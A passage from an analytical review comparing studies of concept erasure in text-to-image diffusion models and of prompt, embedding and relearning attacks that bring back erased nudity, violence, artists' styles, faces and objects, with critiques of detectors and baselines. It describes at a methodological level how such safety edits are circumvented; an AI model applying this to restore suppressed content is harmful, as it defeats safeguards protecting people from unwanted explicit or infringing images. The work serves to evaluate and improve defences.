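FMN, AC and Selective Amnesia, which the conference version moved to an appendix, may treat objects differently from faces because each method needs something to replace the erased concept. Pham and colleagues replaced objects with kangaroos in all three cases. They replaced the actors with middle-aged people and, for Selective Amnesia, also clowns. A kangaroo has little in common with a chainsaw, but one middle-aged face is already similar to another, which may leave an attack less to change. Under attack, AC, for example, kept objects down to 58% of their original rate but let the actors return to 84%.

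A low attack success rate can also be a sign that erasure damaged the model. Pham and colleagues found that where the attack failed to bring back objects erased with FMN, the model had also become bad at drawing unrelated things.

The search for a vector also ran longer for each actor (5,000 steps) than for each object (1,000 steps), with a similar number of example pictures (25 and 30). With only 1,000 steps, the actors' rate might have been lower. We also can't conclude much about people in general from two film stars whose faces are all over the web.

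Styles had the fewest example pictures, six per style, and people rather than a classifier judged the results. Fifty people looked at five real works in a style and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the picture had the same style. The styles included those of Van Gogh, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kelly McKernan and the *Ajin: Demi-Human* films. The average rating rose from 1.31 for the erased models to 3.7 under attack, or 3.85 for the four methods in the conference version.

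These ratings are higher than those for the unedited model's images in the same styles. The attack can't have recovered more of a style than the model had before, unless the artist's name was a weak prompt for it, so some of what the raters saw may come from the six example pictures. However, vectors that Pham and colleagues learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced his style in the unedited model, which suggests that the vectors represent something both models share. This might be Van Gogh's style itself or a combination of more general features, such as thick strokes and strong yellows, that no erasure method was designed to remove.

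The figures for nudity are the hardest to interpret. The attack raised the average number of detected body parts from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unedited model. These figures count body parts, not pictures, and one picture can contain several. The 100 seems to be an average over the eight types of body part counted with NudeNet, which include armpits, bellies and feet. The exact value, 99.75, times eight is 798. This is close to the total of 796 in the ESD paper for the same 4,703 prompts, so that total probably counts body parts too.

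The attacked model produced 1.7 times as much nudity as the unedited one, but the two received different prompts, so the ratio doesn't show how strongly nudity came back. Pham and colleagues placed the learned vector in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, although the unedited model had produced exposed body parts for only 382 of them. Every prompt to the attacked model therefore included a request for nudity, while the unedited model received the prompts unchanged. A fairer comparison would add a similar request to the unedited model's prompts. The attacker also learned the nudity vector from those 382 pictures, compared with six for a style.

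Even so, the counts under attack vary widely by eraser, from 5 for Selective Amnesia to 253 for AC. Selective Amnesia resisted the attack best, but it also made the model's images of other things worse.

### A relearning attack on two generators

In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of concepts. On both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux, they attacked nudity, violence and the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, plus three groups from an earlier study of Flux: entities such as cars, cats and shoes; abstractions such as smoke, shadows or a yellow bag; and relationships such as hugging and kissing.

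The attacker can retrain the erased model and also has the original, unedited one. The original generates the example pictures, and its responses to the concept are used to train the erased model. Retraining takes about 2.4 minutes for Stable Diffusion and 5 minutes for Flux, and then works for every prompt.

Someone who has the original model has little need to repair an erased copy, so this attack is more interesting as a measurement than as a threat. But like any relearning attack, it may teach the model the concept from scratch. To test whether any pictures would work, Tae and colleagues used landscapes as examples instead of nudes. Far less nudity returned to ESD's models (10.5% instead of 33.0% on Stable Diffusion, and 2.8% instead of 38.3% on Flux). However, they had no control model that had never learned the concept.

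The nudity evaluation used 95 I2P prompts, with three pictures per prompt, and scored the results in two ways. The strict score counts exposed female breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses. The permissive score also counts men's chests, bellies, armpits and feet. In one test, 44 of 285 pictures were positive only under the permissive score, and in 21 of these the only exposed body part the detector found was an armpit.

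| Nudity score, average of six erasers | Unedited model | Erased | After relearning | Surviving share under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, strict | 52.3% | 8.6% | 40.3% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, permissive | 69.5% | 18.8% | 54.9% | 79% |
| Flux, strict | 19.7% | 7.6% | 50.5% | 257% |
| Flux, permissive | 51.6% | 23.7% | 68.0% | 132% |

On Stable Diffusion, the attack restores nudity to a little under four fifths of its original rate, whichever score is used. On Flux, it produces far more nudity than the unedited model did, probably because it trains the erased model towards an exaggerated version of the original's response. When Tae and colleagues trained ESD's Flux model towards the unexaggerated response, the strict rate was only 10.9%, little more than half the original model's. The high scores on Flux therefore partly reflect nudity that the attack adds.

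The published averages can't be compared directly across kinds of concept because they cover six erasers for nudity and violence, three for the two painters and two for the other groups. Only ESD and EraseAnything, an eraser designed for Flux, are included in every average. When only these two are averaged, nudity does not have the highest return rate on either generator. On Stable Diffusion, Picasso's style returns in 90% of pictures, followed by abstractions at 71%, entities and violence at 62%, Van Gogh at 56%, strictly scored nudity at 48% and relationships at 40%. On Flux, violence, Picasso and abstractions all return in about 67% of pictures, entities in 60%, relationships in 47%, strictly scored nudity in 43% and Van Gogh in 24%. The permissive score raises nudity to 62% on Stable Diffusion and 60% on Flux, level with entities on both.

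Relationships are among the hardest concepts to recover, but the test for recovery also suits them unusually poorly. For entities, abstractions and relationships, Tae and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. A picture counts only if its own caption receives at least 90% of the total weight among the ten captions in its group. A hug that also looks a little like a kiss can fail this test, while a car is less likely to be confused with a cat. The researchers acknowledge that recognisable pictures may fail for this reason.

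Twenty volunteers also rated how clearly the concept had returned in pictures from this attack and from an older relearning attack, covering everything except nudity. The average scores were 4.62 out of 5 for this attack and 4.52 for the older one. Yet CLIP had recognized the concept in only 12% to 20% of the older attack's relationship pictures. CLIP may well be failing to detect hugs that people can see, but the ratings can't confirm this because relationships were only one of the five groups the volunteers saw.

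For the same three groups, the researchers first dropped every concept that scored too low on the unedited model. This left six of the ten relationships for Stable Diffusion and five for Flux. They also dropped "celebrity", the study's closest concept to a likeness, from the Flux tests because the unedited model passed in only 30% of pictures. They did not screen nudity this way, though it would have failed on Flux, where its strict base rate was 19.7%.

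The comparison between the two painters is the cleanest in the study, because Tae and colleagues used the same classifier and erasers for both, with 50 prompts each. Picasso's style returns more often than Van Gogh's, by 34 points on Stable Diffusion and 43 on Flux. The difference is not limited to one attack. Picasso's rate was higher in 27 of 30 comparisons, which covered five attacks (three of them prompt attacks), three erasers and both generators.

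The classifier never ranks Van Gogh or Picasso first for pictures from the unedited Flux model, which is why the study relies on the top-3 rule. But the study doesn't report top-3 rates for the unedited model, so Van Gogh's 24% on Flux could mean that the erasure holds well or that Flux hardly reproduced his style beforehand. The classifier may also find Picasso more readily than Van Gogh in a distorted picture.

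### The three studies side by side

In the table, each arrow goes from the erased model's rate without an attack to its rate under attack. The prompt attack column shows results for ESD, averaged over the four objects. The embedding column shows the average of seven methods, followed by the unedited model's figure in brackets. The relearning columns average ESD and EraseAnything and use the top-3 rule for painters.

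| Concept | Prompt attack (2023) | Embedding attack (2023) | Relearning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2026) | Relearning, Flux (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20 → 76% | 26 → 171 body parts (100) | strict 7 → 48%, permissive 18 → 62% | strict 7 → 43%, permissive 24 → 60% |
| Violence | 81% under attack | – | 35 → 62% | 20 → 67% |
| Van Gogh | top-1 2 → 32%, top-3 16 → 76% | – | 8 → 56% | 1 → 24% |
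| Picasso | – | – | 11 → 90% | 12 → 67% |
| Several styles | – | rating 1.3 → 3.7 of 5 | – | – |
| Real people | – | 8 → 66% (91%) | – | – |
| Objects or entities | 6 → 44% | 10 → 58% (78%) | 15 → 62% | 13 → 60% |
| Abstractions | – | – | 8 → 71% | 3 → 67% |
| Relationships | – | – | 0 → 40% | 5 → 47% |

Within each column, only the ranking is meaningful. Tae and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same combination that Zhang and colleagues had tested in 2023. They found nudity in 17% of pictures under the permissive score and Van Gogh's style in 8% at top-3, while the earlier study had 76% for both. They used different nudity prompts and don't seem to have counted prompts that already worked without an attack, since several of their rates fall when the attack begins. But only 16% of the Van Gogh prompts had worked without an attack in 2023, so leaving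 those out can't explain a drop from 76% to 8%. Either the two ESD models differed or the attack worked much less well the second time.

The results show nudity returning more easily than objects in only one case, prompt attacks on ESD. Under prompt attacks on FMN, the two return equally easily. Under relearning, they also return equally easily if armpits count as nudity, but objects return more easily if armpits don't count. The embedding attack results for the two can't be compared because nudity is measured by a count of body parts and objects by a share of pictures.

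Whether nudity or Van Gogh's style returns more often also varies. Under the prompt attack, nudity returns much more often than Van Gogh at top-1 and as often at top-3. Under relearning, Van Gogh returns more often than strictly scored nudity on Stable Diffusion but far less often on Flux. The only results for real people come from the embedding attack, where the choice of erasers is enough to change whether faces or objects return more often.

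The ranking of erasers also depends on the attack. The prompt attack succeeded less often against ESD than against FMN for every concept, and relearning succeeded less often against ESD than against EraseAnything for every concept on both generators. Under the embedding attack, however, FMN was more resistant than ESD. The attack succeeded against FMN in 45% of cases for objects and 47% for the actors, compared with 60% and 61% for ESD. FMN's better results here are probably partly due to the damage it did to unrelated pictures.

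Newer studies still change other parts of the experiment along with the concept. *VisualErase* trained its eraser on 1,000 pairs of pictures for Van Gogh, 109 for nudity and 50 for Taylor Swift. It also compared the eraser with different rival methods for each concept, because finished models were not available for every kind.

Two patterns are more stable, though each comes from a single study. Relationships returned less often than entities or abstractions for both erasers and both generators, with CLIP as the detector in every case. Picasso's style returned more often than Van Gogh's under nearly every attack. The gap between the two painters, like the one between churches and garbage trucks, is between concepts of the same kind, and it is as wide as most gaps between different kinds.

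## Why nudity comes back

People usually explain nudity's reputation for returning after erasure with four claims, each at least partly true. Nudity has many names, so an edit aimed at one of them leaves the others working. It appears under prompts that don't mention it. It shares skin, anatomy and poses with ordinary pictures of people, which the model must still be able to draw. And the training data contained a great deal of it. But the first and third claims also apply to churches, which can be described in many ways and share walls and windows with other buildings. The four claims explain why nudity returns more often than churches only if they apply more strongly to nudity and also affect what an attack can recover.

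### Five words for one concept

The most direct evidence about names comes from the AEGIS paper, in which Li and colleagues measured what happens to related words when an eraser targets only one of them. They used "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". For each word, they recorded the noise that the generator predicts at the first step, when the picture is still pure noise, z_T. In the original model, the distance between words a and b is

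d₀(a,b) = ‖ε₀(z_T,a) − ε₀(z_T,b)‖²,

the squared length of the difference between the two predictions. A small distance means that both words start the picture off in nearly the same direction. A second distance compares the erased model's prediction ε with the original model's prediction ε₀:

d₁(a,b) = ‖ε(z_T,a) − ε₀(z_T,b)‖².

When a and b are the same word, d₁ measures how far erasure moved that word's prediction.

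In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were much further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD substantially moved the predictions for "nudity" and "naked", but hardly moved those for the other three words.

ESD's training objective explains the pattern. Suppose the training target lies a distance √Δ from the original prediction for "nudity", and training brings the new prediction to within √δ of that target. By the triangle inequality, the new prediction must then lie at least √Δ − √δ from the original one, provided that the training error is also this small at the first step. Successful training therefore has to change the prediction for "nudity". The objective doesn't include "erotic", so the prediction for that word changes only as a side effect of the new weights. "Naked" puts the network in nearly the same state as "nudity",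 so a weight change that alters one prediction also alters the other. Predictions for more distant words depend less on whatever training changed.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each of the five words was from a prompt found by an attack, within the erased model. All five were close to it, so they suspected that attack prompts sit near the centre of the group. When they built ESD's training target from a learned vector near that centre, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 26%, as expected if attack prompts do sit there.

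These distances describe only the first step of generation, and they don't show that the distant words still produce nudity. "Impure" hardly describes a naked body, so erasure may have had little to change. The experiment also doesn't compare these words with a set such as "church", "chapel" and "cathedral". Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, assert that no single word covers the full scope of a concept, and they had a chatbot expand "church" into a range of descriptions before erasing it.

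Adding missing names to the edit does not reliably help, so they are probably not the main problem. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared erasing "nudity" alone with erasing four words together. On I2P, the longer list raised the share of nude images removed from 49% to 65% for UCE, but lowered it from 72% to 64% for ESD-u and from 82% to 72% for AdvUnlearn. When they gave ESD-u fourteen words covering nudity, violence and horror, it removed only 5% of unsafe images across four prompt sets. ESD trains on one condition at a time, and a long string of unpleasant words is probably a poor stand-in for any single prompt a user would write. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) also reports that erasing more words brings little improvement and can damage harmless concepts.

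The word "nudity" also covers more than the AEGIS distances suggest. In another test by Chen and colleagues, using "nudity" as a negative prompt removed 80% of the unsafe images for prompts about "sex" and 60% for prompts about "genitalia", while using "genitalia" removed only 15% of those for prompts about "nudity". Each percentage seems to be based on about twenty images. Still, together with the mixed results of longer word lists, these results suggest that targeting too few words is a weakness of some erasers rather than a general reason why nudity returns.

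### Prompts that don't ask for it

Users of Stable Diffusion wrote the prompts in I2P. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected them for *Safe Latent Diffusion* from Lexica, a website that stores generated pictures with their prompts. They searched for seven kinds of inappropriate content using 26 keywords and phrases, and took the prompts for the top 250 pictures from each search. Lexica ranks results by how well the picture matches the search term, so a prompt could enter the set because its picture showed a nude, even if its text described only a portrait, a painter and a kind of lighting.

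Perspective, a tool that scores offensive language, rates only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. But a politely worded request for a nude painting could also score low, so this is weaker evidence that the prompts are innocent than it may seem. The prompts do produce unwanted pictures. Schramowski and colleagues' detectors flagged 39% of the unedited model's images overall and 35% in the sexual category. In Chen and colleagues' study, three people labelled one picture for each prompt and found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures.

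Art and portrait prompts can lead to nudity because the model learns from whole pictures, while captions describe only parts of them. The caption of an old painting may give the artist, subject and medium without mentioning that the figure is undressed. If enough pictures with similar captions contain nudes, those words alone make the model more likely to generate nudity.

Schramowski and colleagues found this kind of association with nationalities. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries from short, neutral prompts about the human body that differed only in the country. On average, 35% of the images were nudes, but for Japan over 75% were. The training data had the same bias, with explicit nudity in 90% of the 100 training images closest to the prompt for Japan, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

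Training an eraser on the word "nudity" does not directly target such associations, and this is the strongest part of the usual explanation. It explains why a fifth of the standard nudity prompts still worked on ESD before any attack. It is less clear how much harder it is to suppress prompts that don't mention nudity. An earlier version of the NSFW evaluation, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), divided prompts that had produced unsafe images into openly toxic ones and the rest. Averaged over fourteen method variants, erasure removed 60% of unsafe images for the toxic prompts and 57% for the others. The gap was wider for ESD-u, which removed 47% and 37%. However, the split covers all unsafe content and relies on toxicity scores, so it is only a rough guide to whether a prompt mentions nudity.

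Nudity tests also contain indirect prompts partly because of how researchers chose the prompts. They selected nudity prompts by what the pictures showed, but they usually wrote object prompts that name the object. Someone could search Lexica for pictures of churches and collect the prompts behind them, and many would probably mention only a village, a funeral or a Gothic skyline. Until someone tests objects this way, the nudity tests will be harder than the object tests they are compared with.

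### Bodies the model has to keep

If nudity and ordinary people depend on the same features, removing one should damage the other. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with nudity erased by a different method or setting. They took 200 nudity prompts from I2P and had a chatbot rewrite each one without the nudity. A model that answers questions about pictures then scored how well the resulting images matched the rewritten prompts. They also ran a separate benchmark of composition, which covers skills such as colours, counting and the position of objects, with prompts like "a green banana and a brown dog".

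| Eraser | Nudity removed on I2P | Change on rewritten prompts | Change on composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 32% | −6.6% | −3.5% |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 93% | −9.2% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | −16.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −64.5% | −36.6% |

MACE and AdvUnlearn lowered scores about twice as much on the rewritten prompts as on composition. Scores fell more on the rewritten prompts in 14 of the 17 versions. The two benchmarks score pictures differently, so a 10% fall on one isn't equivalent to a 10% fall on the other, but the pattern suggests that erasing nudity affects nearby content most. ESD is one of the three exceptions, which is a problem for the usual explanation because so many of the reports of returning nudity concern ESD.

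UCE removed 93.5% of the nudity while barely changing the images generated from the rewritten prompts, so shared anatomy doesn't prevent an eraser from suppressing nudity under ordinary prompts. It may still make *robust* removal harder to achieve without damaging related images. AdvUnlearn, which trains against attack prompts, removed all the nudity but did far more damage than UCE. But adversarial training might damage images related to any erased concept, and Komaei Koma and colleagues erased only nudity, so their results don't show whether shared anatomy is the cause.

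Results for other kinds of concept suggest that nudity isn't unusually entangled. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, erasing one painter with ESD reduced the model's success with similar painters by about 70%, and erasing an object reduced its success with similar objects by about a fifth. ESD's loss of 9% on rewritten nudity prompts looks small by comparison, although the measures differ. If entanglement alone determined what returns, styles should be at least as hard to erase as nudity.

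Chen and colleagues tested for damage to anatomy more directly. For each eraser, they took the percentage of exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals it removed and subtracted the percentage of exposed feet, armpits and bellies it removed. A precise eraser should have a large positive score. ESD-x scored 10 points, ESD-u about zero, and SalUn, which trains on nude pictures as well as safe ones, minus 6. Chen and colleagues interpret SalUn's score as a sign that it leads the model to treat the whole human body as nudity. A simpler interpretation of ESD-u's score is that it puts shirts on nude figures, which hides the breasts, belly and armpits together. The score counts only exposed parts, so it can't distinguish a model that draws people clothed from one that can no longer draw people.

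Other papers state the entanglement claim without testing it. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the damage to features that concepts share inside the cross-attention layers, but they measured only pictures. Li, Xiong and colleagues describe erasers that suppress harmless things resembling the target, such as a camera when the target is a gun. There is even less evidence that entanglement helps erased concepts return. To test this, researchers would have to erase several concepts that overlap to different degrees with what the model must keep, then run the same attack on each. The damage to images of people is well documented, but its role in bringing nudity back remains a hypothesis.

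### What filtering the training data changes

Erasure suppresses a concept the model has already learned, while filtering removes images of it before training, so the model has fewer chances to learn it. If nudity returned mainly because the training data contained so much of it, a model trained on filtered data should produce much less.

By one count, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced roughly half as many nudity detections as version 1.4 on the I2P prompts. But when Chen and colleagues tested version 2.1, which also had filtered training data, it produced only 12% fewer nude images than version 1.4 on the same prompts. It produced slightly more on two of their three other prompt sets and 16% more on the third. According to the same detector, ESD-u removed 72% on I2P with a thousand training steps, so it suppressed far more nudity under ordinary prompts than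 an expensive new training run on filtered data.

Several things could explain why filtering did so little. A classifier that screens billions of pictures will miss some. Version 2.0's filter also covered only the image generator's training data. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the text encoder was trained separately, on data nobody filtered for nudity. They describe version 2.0 as essentially a different model, so comparing it with version 1.4 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The half that remained may also consist largely of feet, armpits and bellies, which no filter for explicit images was meant to remove. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) takes version 2.1's remaining nudity as proof that filtering is insufficient, but its detector also classifies individual body parts.

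Filtering leaves the model with many images of swimwear, sport and sculpture, which it could combine into something close to a nude. That would fit the claim about shared anatomy, and it would mean that the number of nudes in the training data matters less than in the usual explanation.

The nationality experiment gives one more hint about frequency. When Schramowski and colleagues applied their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate of nudes for Japan fell from over 75% to 12%, while the average for all 50 countries fell from 35% to 9%. Japan, the country most associated with nudity in the training data, therefore kept less than a sixth of its original rate, compared with about a quarter for the average. The countries stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.52), so the bias did not disappear. Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't change the model's weights, however, and a method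 that does might behave differently.

### Violence as a test case

Comparing nudity with violence helps separate two explanations: that nudity returns because it is a broad concept, or because it shares anatomy with harmless pictures. Violence is at least as broad, since it includes fights, weapons, corpses and blood, and can appear in almost any setting. But it has no fixed anatomy that the model must keep for harmless pictures. Violence should therefore return at least as readily as nudity if breadth makes concepts return, but stay erased more often if shared anatomy is the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because violent pictures usually contain people too.

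Chen and colleagues' two evaluations are well suited to this comparison because they used one detector for every theme. It is a model that answers yes or no when asked whether a picture shows, for example, violence. They attacked the erased models with Ring-A-Bell, a prompt attack that needs no access to the model, using 150 prompts for nudity, 248 for violence and 103 for horror. They report the share of unsafe images that each eraser removed. Subtracting it from 100% gives the surviving share:

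| Eraser | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Violence, ordinary prompts | Nudity, attacked | Violence, attacked | Horror, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 31% | 86% | 56% | 85% | 83% |
| ESD-x | 52% | 59% | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| UCE | 34% | 37% | 51% | 51% | 67% |
| AC | 48% | 21% | 96% | 61% | 90% |
| MACE | 36% | 33% | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27% | 5% | 8% | 0.3% | 16% |

Nudity and violence survive about equally. Averaged over all nine variants that involve fine-tuning, including three not in the table, 58% of nudity and 57% of violence survived the attack. Under ordinary prompts, the averages were 40% and 44%. The earlier results also show no consistent difference, since the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack recovered violence slightly more often than nudity from ESD but less often from FMN.

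Horror is the most diffuse of the three themes, because it often depends on mood more than on anything visible, and 70% of it survived. This result fits breadth better than shared anatomy as an explanation for why erased themes return. But Chen and colleagues found that the detector tends to label unclear faces as disturbing, and a damaged generator draws many unclear faces, so some of the images counted as horror may just be badly drawn.

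The choice of layers matters as much as the theme. Under ordinary prompts, ESD-u left 86% of violence and ESD-x left 59%, but ESD-u was better at removing nudity. Chen and colleagues suggest that ESD-u suits tangible targets such as bodies, while ESD-x suits atmosphere. They also used the same settings for every theme, which a developer would probably adjust. In the earlier evaluation, whose five themes also included hateful and political content, erasers generally did better on sexual and political images than on abstract themes. Nudity is therefore one of the easier unsafe concepts to suppress.

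*VisualErase* offers a different kind of evidence that nudity's breadth helps it return. It trains the model on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. When the researchers changed only the attention layers, Van Gogh's style never returned under TINA+, an inversion attack that uses no text, but nudity returned in 6.8% of cases. Changing the layers outside cross-attention instead reduced this to 0.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to nudity's greater variety of poses, anatomy, composition and rendering. That is plausible, but Van Gogh's style also had about nine times as many training pairs, so the smaller set for nudity may have covered less of that variety.

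### How much comes from the detector

The rival explanation is that nudity seems to return mostly because detectors count any exposed body part and many test prompts already produce nudity before the attack. These two causes overlap, because the lenient detector also accounts for most of the high pre-attack rate. On ordinary prompts, NudeNet finds nudity in 21% of ESD's pictures, while the stricter check in *VisualErase* finds it in 2.5%.

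The lenient score includes exposed body parts that aren't explicit. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), NudeNet found 818 exposed parts in the unedited model's pictures and 118 after ESD, but only 36 of those 118 were female breasts, buttocks or genitals. ESD had removed 90% of the explicit anatomy and 82% of the rest. The score also depends on the detector's confidence cut-off. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced ESD's nudity rate on I2P from 5.3% to 0.2%, and AC's from 13.8% to 1.7%. NudeNet matched the human labels on 82% of Chen and colleagues' pictures, but only 16% of those pictures contained nudity, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right on 84%.

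Prompt attacks do bring back some nudity, but much less than the best-known figures suggest, because a lenient detector inflates them. With the stricter check and a generous allowance for missed cases, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against ESD only about 10% of the time, so the lenient detector accounts for close to nine tenths of the reported rate. The same attack recovers Taylor Swift's face from ESD in 98% of cases, even under the strict first-match rule. A newer benchmark that grades outcomes instead of using a yes-or-no detector suggests a somewhat higher figure for nudity, with *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reporting ESD failure rates of 9% to 31% on four prompt sets from attack research.

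The detector explains much less of the nudity reported under stronger attacks. Under the embedding attack, the stricter check finds recognisable nudity in 46.5% of ESD's cases, compared with 74.7% for NudeNet. Under TINA+, it finds nudity in 39.0%, close to the unerased model's 42.4%. Neither attack depends on finding the right words, so a shortage of names or indirect prompts can't explain these results. Much of the ability to draw nude bodies evidently survives ESD.

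That ability isn't peculiar to nudity either. *VisualErase* reports embedding-attack results for both nudity and Van Gogh's style on six existing erasers. Under the stricter check for nudity and the top-1 rule for style, nudity returned more often than Van Gogh's style after erasure with ESD and AdvUnlearn, and less often with the other four. These rates have no usable baseline, because the same attack produced nudity in only 3.5% of cases on the unerased model, far below the 35.6% from ordinary prompts. Nudity returned much more often only with ESD, at 46.5% against 8% for Van Gogh's style. That gap may partly reflect different edits, since researchers usually erase nudity with ESD-u and styles with ESD-x.

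## How well artistic styles stay erased

Researchers almost always start from an artist's name when they erase a style. *SELECT* (2025) covers 200 artists with five prompt templates, all of which contain the name. Some templates ask for an image in the artist's style, while another asks for a famous artwork by the artist. A painter's name is associated with particular pictures as well as a style, so an edit aimed at the name may remove some of these associations and leave others.

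### What a painter's name carries

An artist's name stands for surface features such as brushwork, palette and texture, but also for typical subjects, such as Van Gogh's sunflowers and cypresses, and famous single works, such as *The Starry Night*. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) used ChatGPT to list phrases that characterise individual artists, and the lists mix all three. Andy Warhol's list includes screen printing, celebrity portraits and a Campbell's soup can. Picasso's includes geometric art, guitar collages and *Guernica*, along with his Blue and Rose Periods, whose paintings look little like *Guernica*.

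An erased style can return when a prompt names one of the artist's famous works. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* reports that after several existing methods had erased Van Gogh, the prompt "The Starry Night" still produced pictures closely resembling his work. Liu, An and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with people in *RealEra*, where a request for a still from *Mission: Impossible* could bring back Tom Cruise after an earlier method had erased him. They didn't run a similar test with painting titles.

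The surface features of a style can return when a prompt describes them. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) deleted the artist's name from prompts before giving them to an unedited model. Prompts that described Van Gogh's brushstrokes and colours still produced his style. An artist's typical subject can also appear without these features, as in a photorealistic vase of sunflowers, but few people would say the style had returned.

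An artist's brushwork can't always be separated from his well-known paintings. *Obliviate* (2026) erased Van Gogh from autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, and found that his swirling skies remained after some competing methods were used. Those swirls are both an example of his brushwork and the most memorable part of *The Starry Night*.

### What each judge notices

The usual WikiArt classifier would probably label both a near-copy of *The Starry Night* and an image of a car in thick, swirling paint as Van Gogh. The near-copy may be a memorised picture, so only the car image clearly shows that the model can apply the style to something new.

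Many papers use CLIP to score how well a picture matches a phrase such as "in the style of Van Gogh". According to *EGLOCE* (2026), CLIP is largely insensitive to local texture such as brushstrokes, so it probably responds more to subjects and famous compositions. Another common measure, LPIPS, estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It shows how much an edit changed a picture but not whether it removed the style, so a ruined picture can be mistaken for a thorough erasure.

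Newer papers use a chatbot to judge whether an image shows the erased style. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) instructs GPT-4o-mini to consider brushwork, palette, composition and texture, and to answer "no" if uncertain. These instructions leave out the artist's typical subjects and lower the measured rate at which the style returns.

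Which eraser appears stronger can depend on the measure used. Zhang and colleagues found that, across seven styles, ESD-x lowered the CLIP style score more than ESD-u (by 4.3 points versus 2.7), but ESD-u changed a measure of texture more (0.115 versus 0.097).

Human judges avoid some of these problems. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) asked thirty people to choose the painter of each picture from five names. They recognised Van Gogh in 84% of the unedited model's pictures, and in 26% to 43% of those made with five methods that steer generation without changing the weights. Random guessing would give about 20%, so the best method removed nearly everything people could recognise under ordinary prompts.

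### Why most tests use Van Gogh

Beerens and colleagues say they test Van Gogh because many other papers do and because models with his style already erased are available to download. Studies that test more styles often draw on the same ten names. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them because Stable Diffusion reproduces their styles faithfully. Five are famous (Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio). The other five, which it calls modern, are Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the *Ajin: Demi-Human* series.

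Van Gogh's style is also unusually easy to measure. In *ActErase* (2026), the style classifier ranked him first for 80% of the pictures that unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from prompts for his work. For prompts naming Leonardo da Vinci, it never ranked Leonardo first and placed him in the top three for only 10% of the pictures. Every eraser therefore gets an almost perfect score on Leonardo, whether or not it works. Most of what researchers know about erased styles comes from tests on Van Gogh, whose brushwork is very recognisable and whose pictures are among the most reproduced in the world.

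### Van Gogh, Picasso and less famous artists

In studies that use a shared attack, Picasso's style usually returns more often than Van Gogh's. The table shows whether this also holds under ordinary prompts, using top-3 rates from *ActErase*, with the surviving share in brackets.

| Eraser | Van Gogh | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% |
| ESD | 68% (77%) | 30% (31%) |
| UCE | 20% (23%) | 30% (31%) |
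| ConceptPrune | 8% (9%) | 34% (35%) |
| STEREO | 6% (7%) | 14% (14%) |
| TRCE | 2% (2%) | 12% (12%) |
| ActErase | 6% (7%) | 14% (14%) |

Picasso's style survives more often than Van Gogh's under every eraser except ESD. But each painter has only 50 prompts, so the difference between 6% and 14% is three pictures versus seven. Only two gaps are too wide to be chance, and they favor Van Gogh under ESD and Picasso under ConceptPrune. Van Gogh's 68% under ESD is also far above the 16% in the 2023 prompt-attack study, so the two papers evidently used different ESD models.

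Picasso's style may persist because it depends less than Van Gogh's on brushwork, texture and colour, the features Zhang and colleagues designed their method to erase. They expect more difficulty with styles that depend on deformed objects, geometry or composition, as much of Picasso's work does. Picasso's name also covers several different looks, so an edit might remove one and leave another. Another possible explanation is that the classifier lists Picasso for many pictures that only look modern. It ranked him first for only 20% of the unedited model's pictures but in its top three for 98%.

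There is little evidence on less famous artists. Gandikota and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how much ESD changed pictures in each erased style. The average was 0.38 for the five modern names and 0.39 for four famous painters. Both groups ranged from 0.32 to about 0.47, so fame made little difference to the size of the change. *TEA* (2026) found that one eraser, GLoCE, gave substantially different results for Van Gogh and McKernan. Pham and colleagues' embedding attack recovered styles from both famous and living artists, but none of these results shows whether a living artist's style returns more or less easily than Van Gogh's.

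The 100 "artists" that Lu and colleagues erased with MACE include painters, photographers and sculptors, but also the Brothers Grimm, who collected folk tales, and the comics writer Brian K. Vaughan. A writer's name can bring up only pictures that other people drew. "Style" in this literature therefore means whatever a model associates with a creator's name, and those associations vary too much to treat as one kind of concept with one recovery rate.

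### What attacks recover

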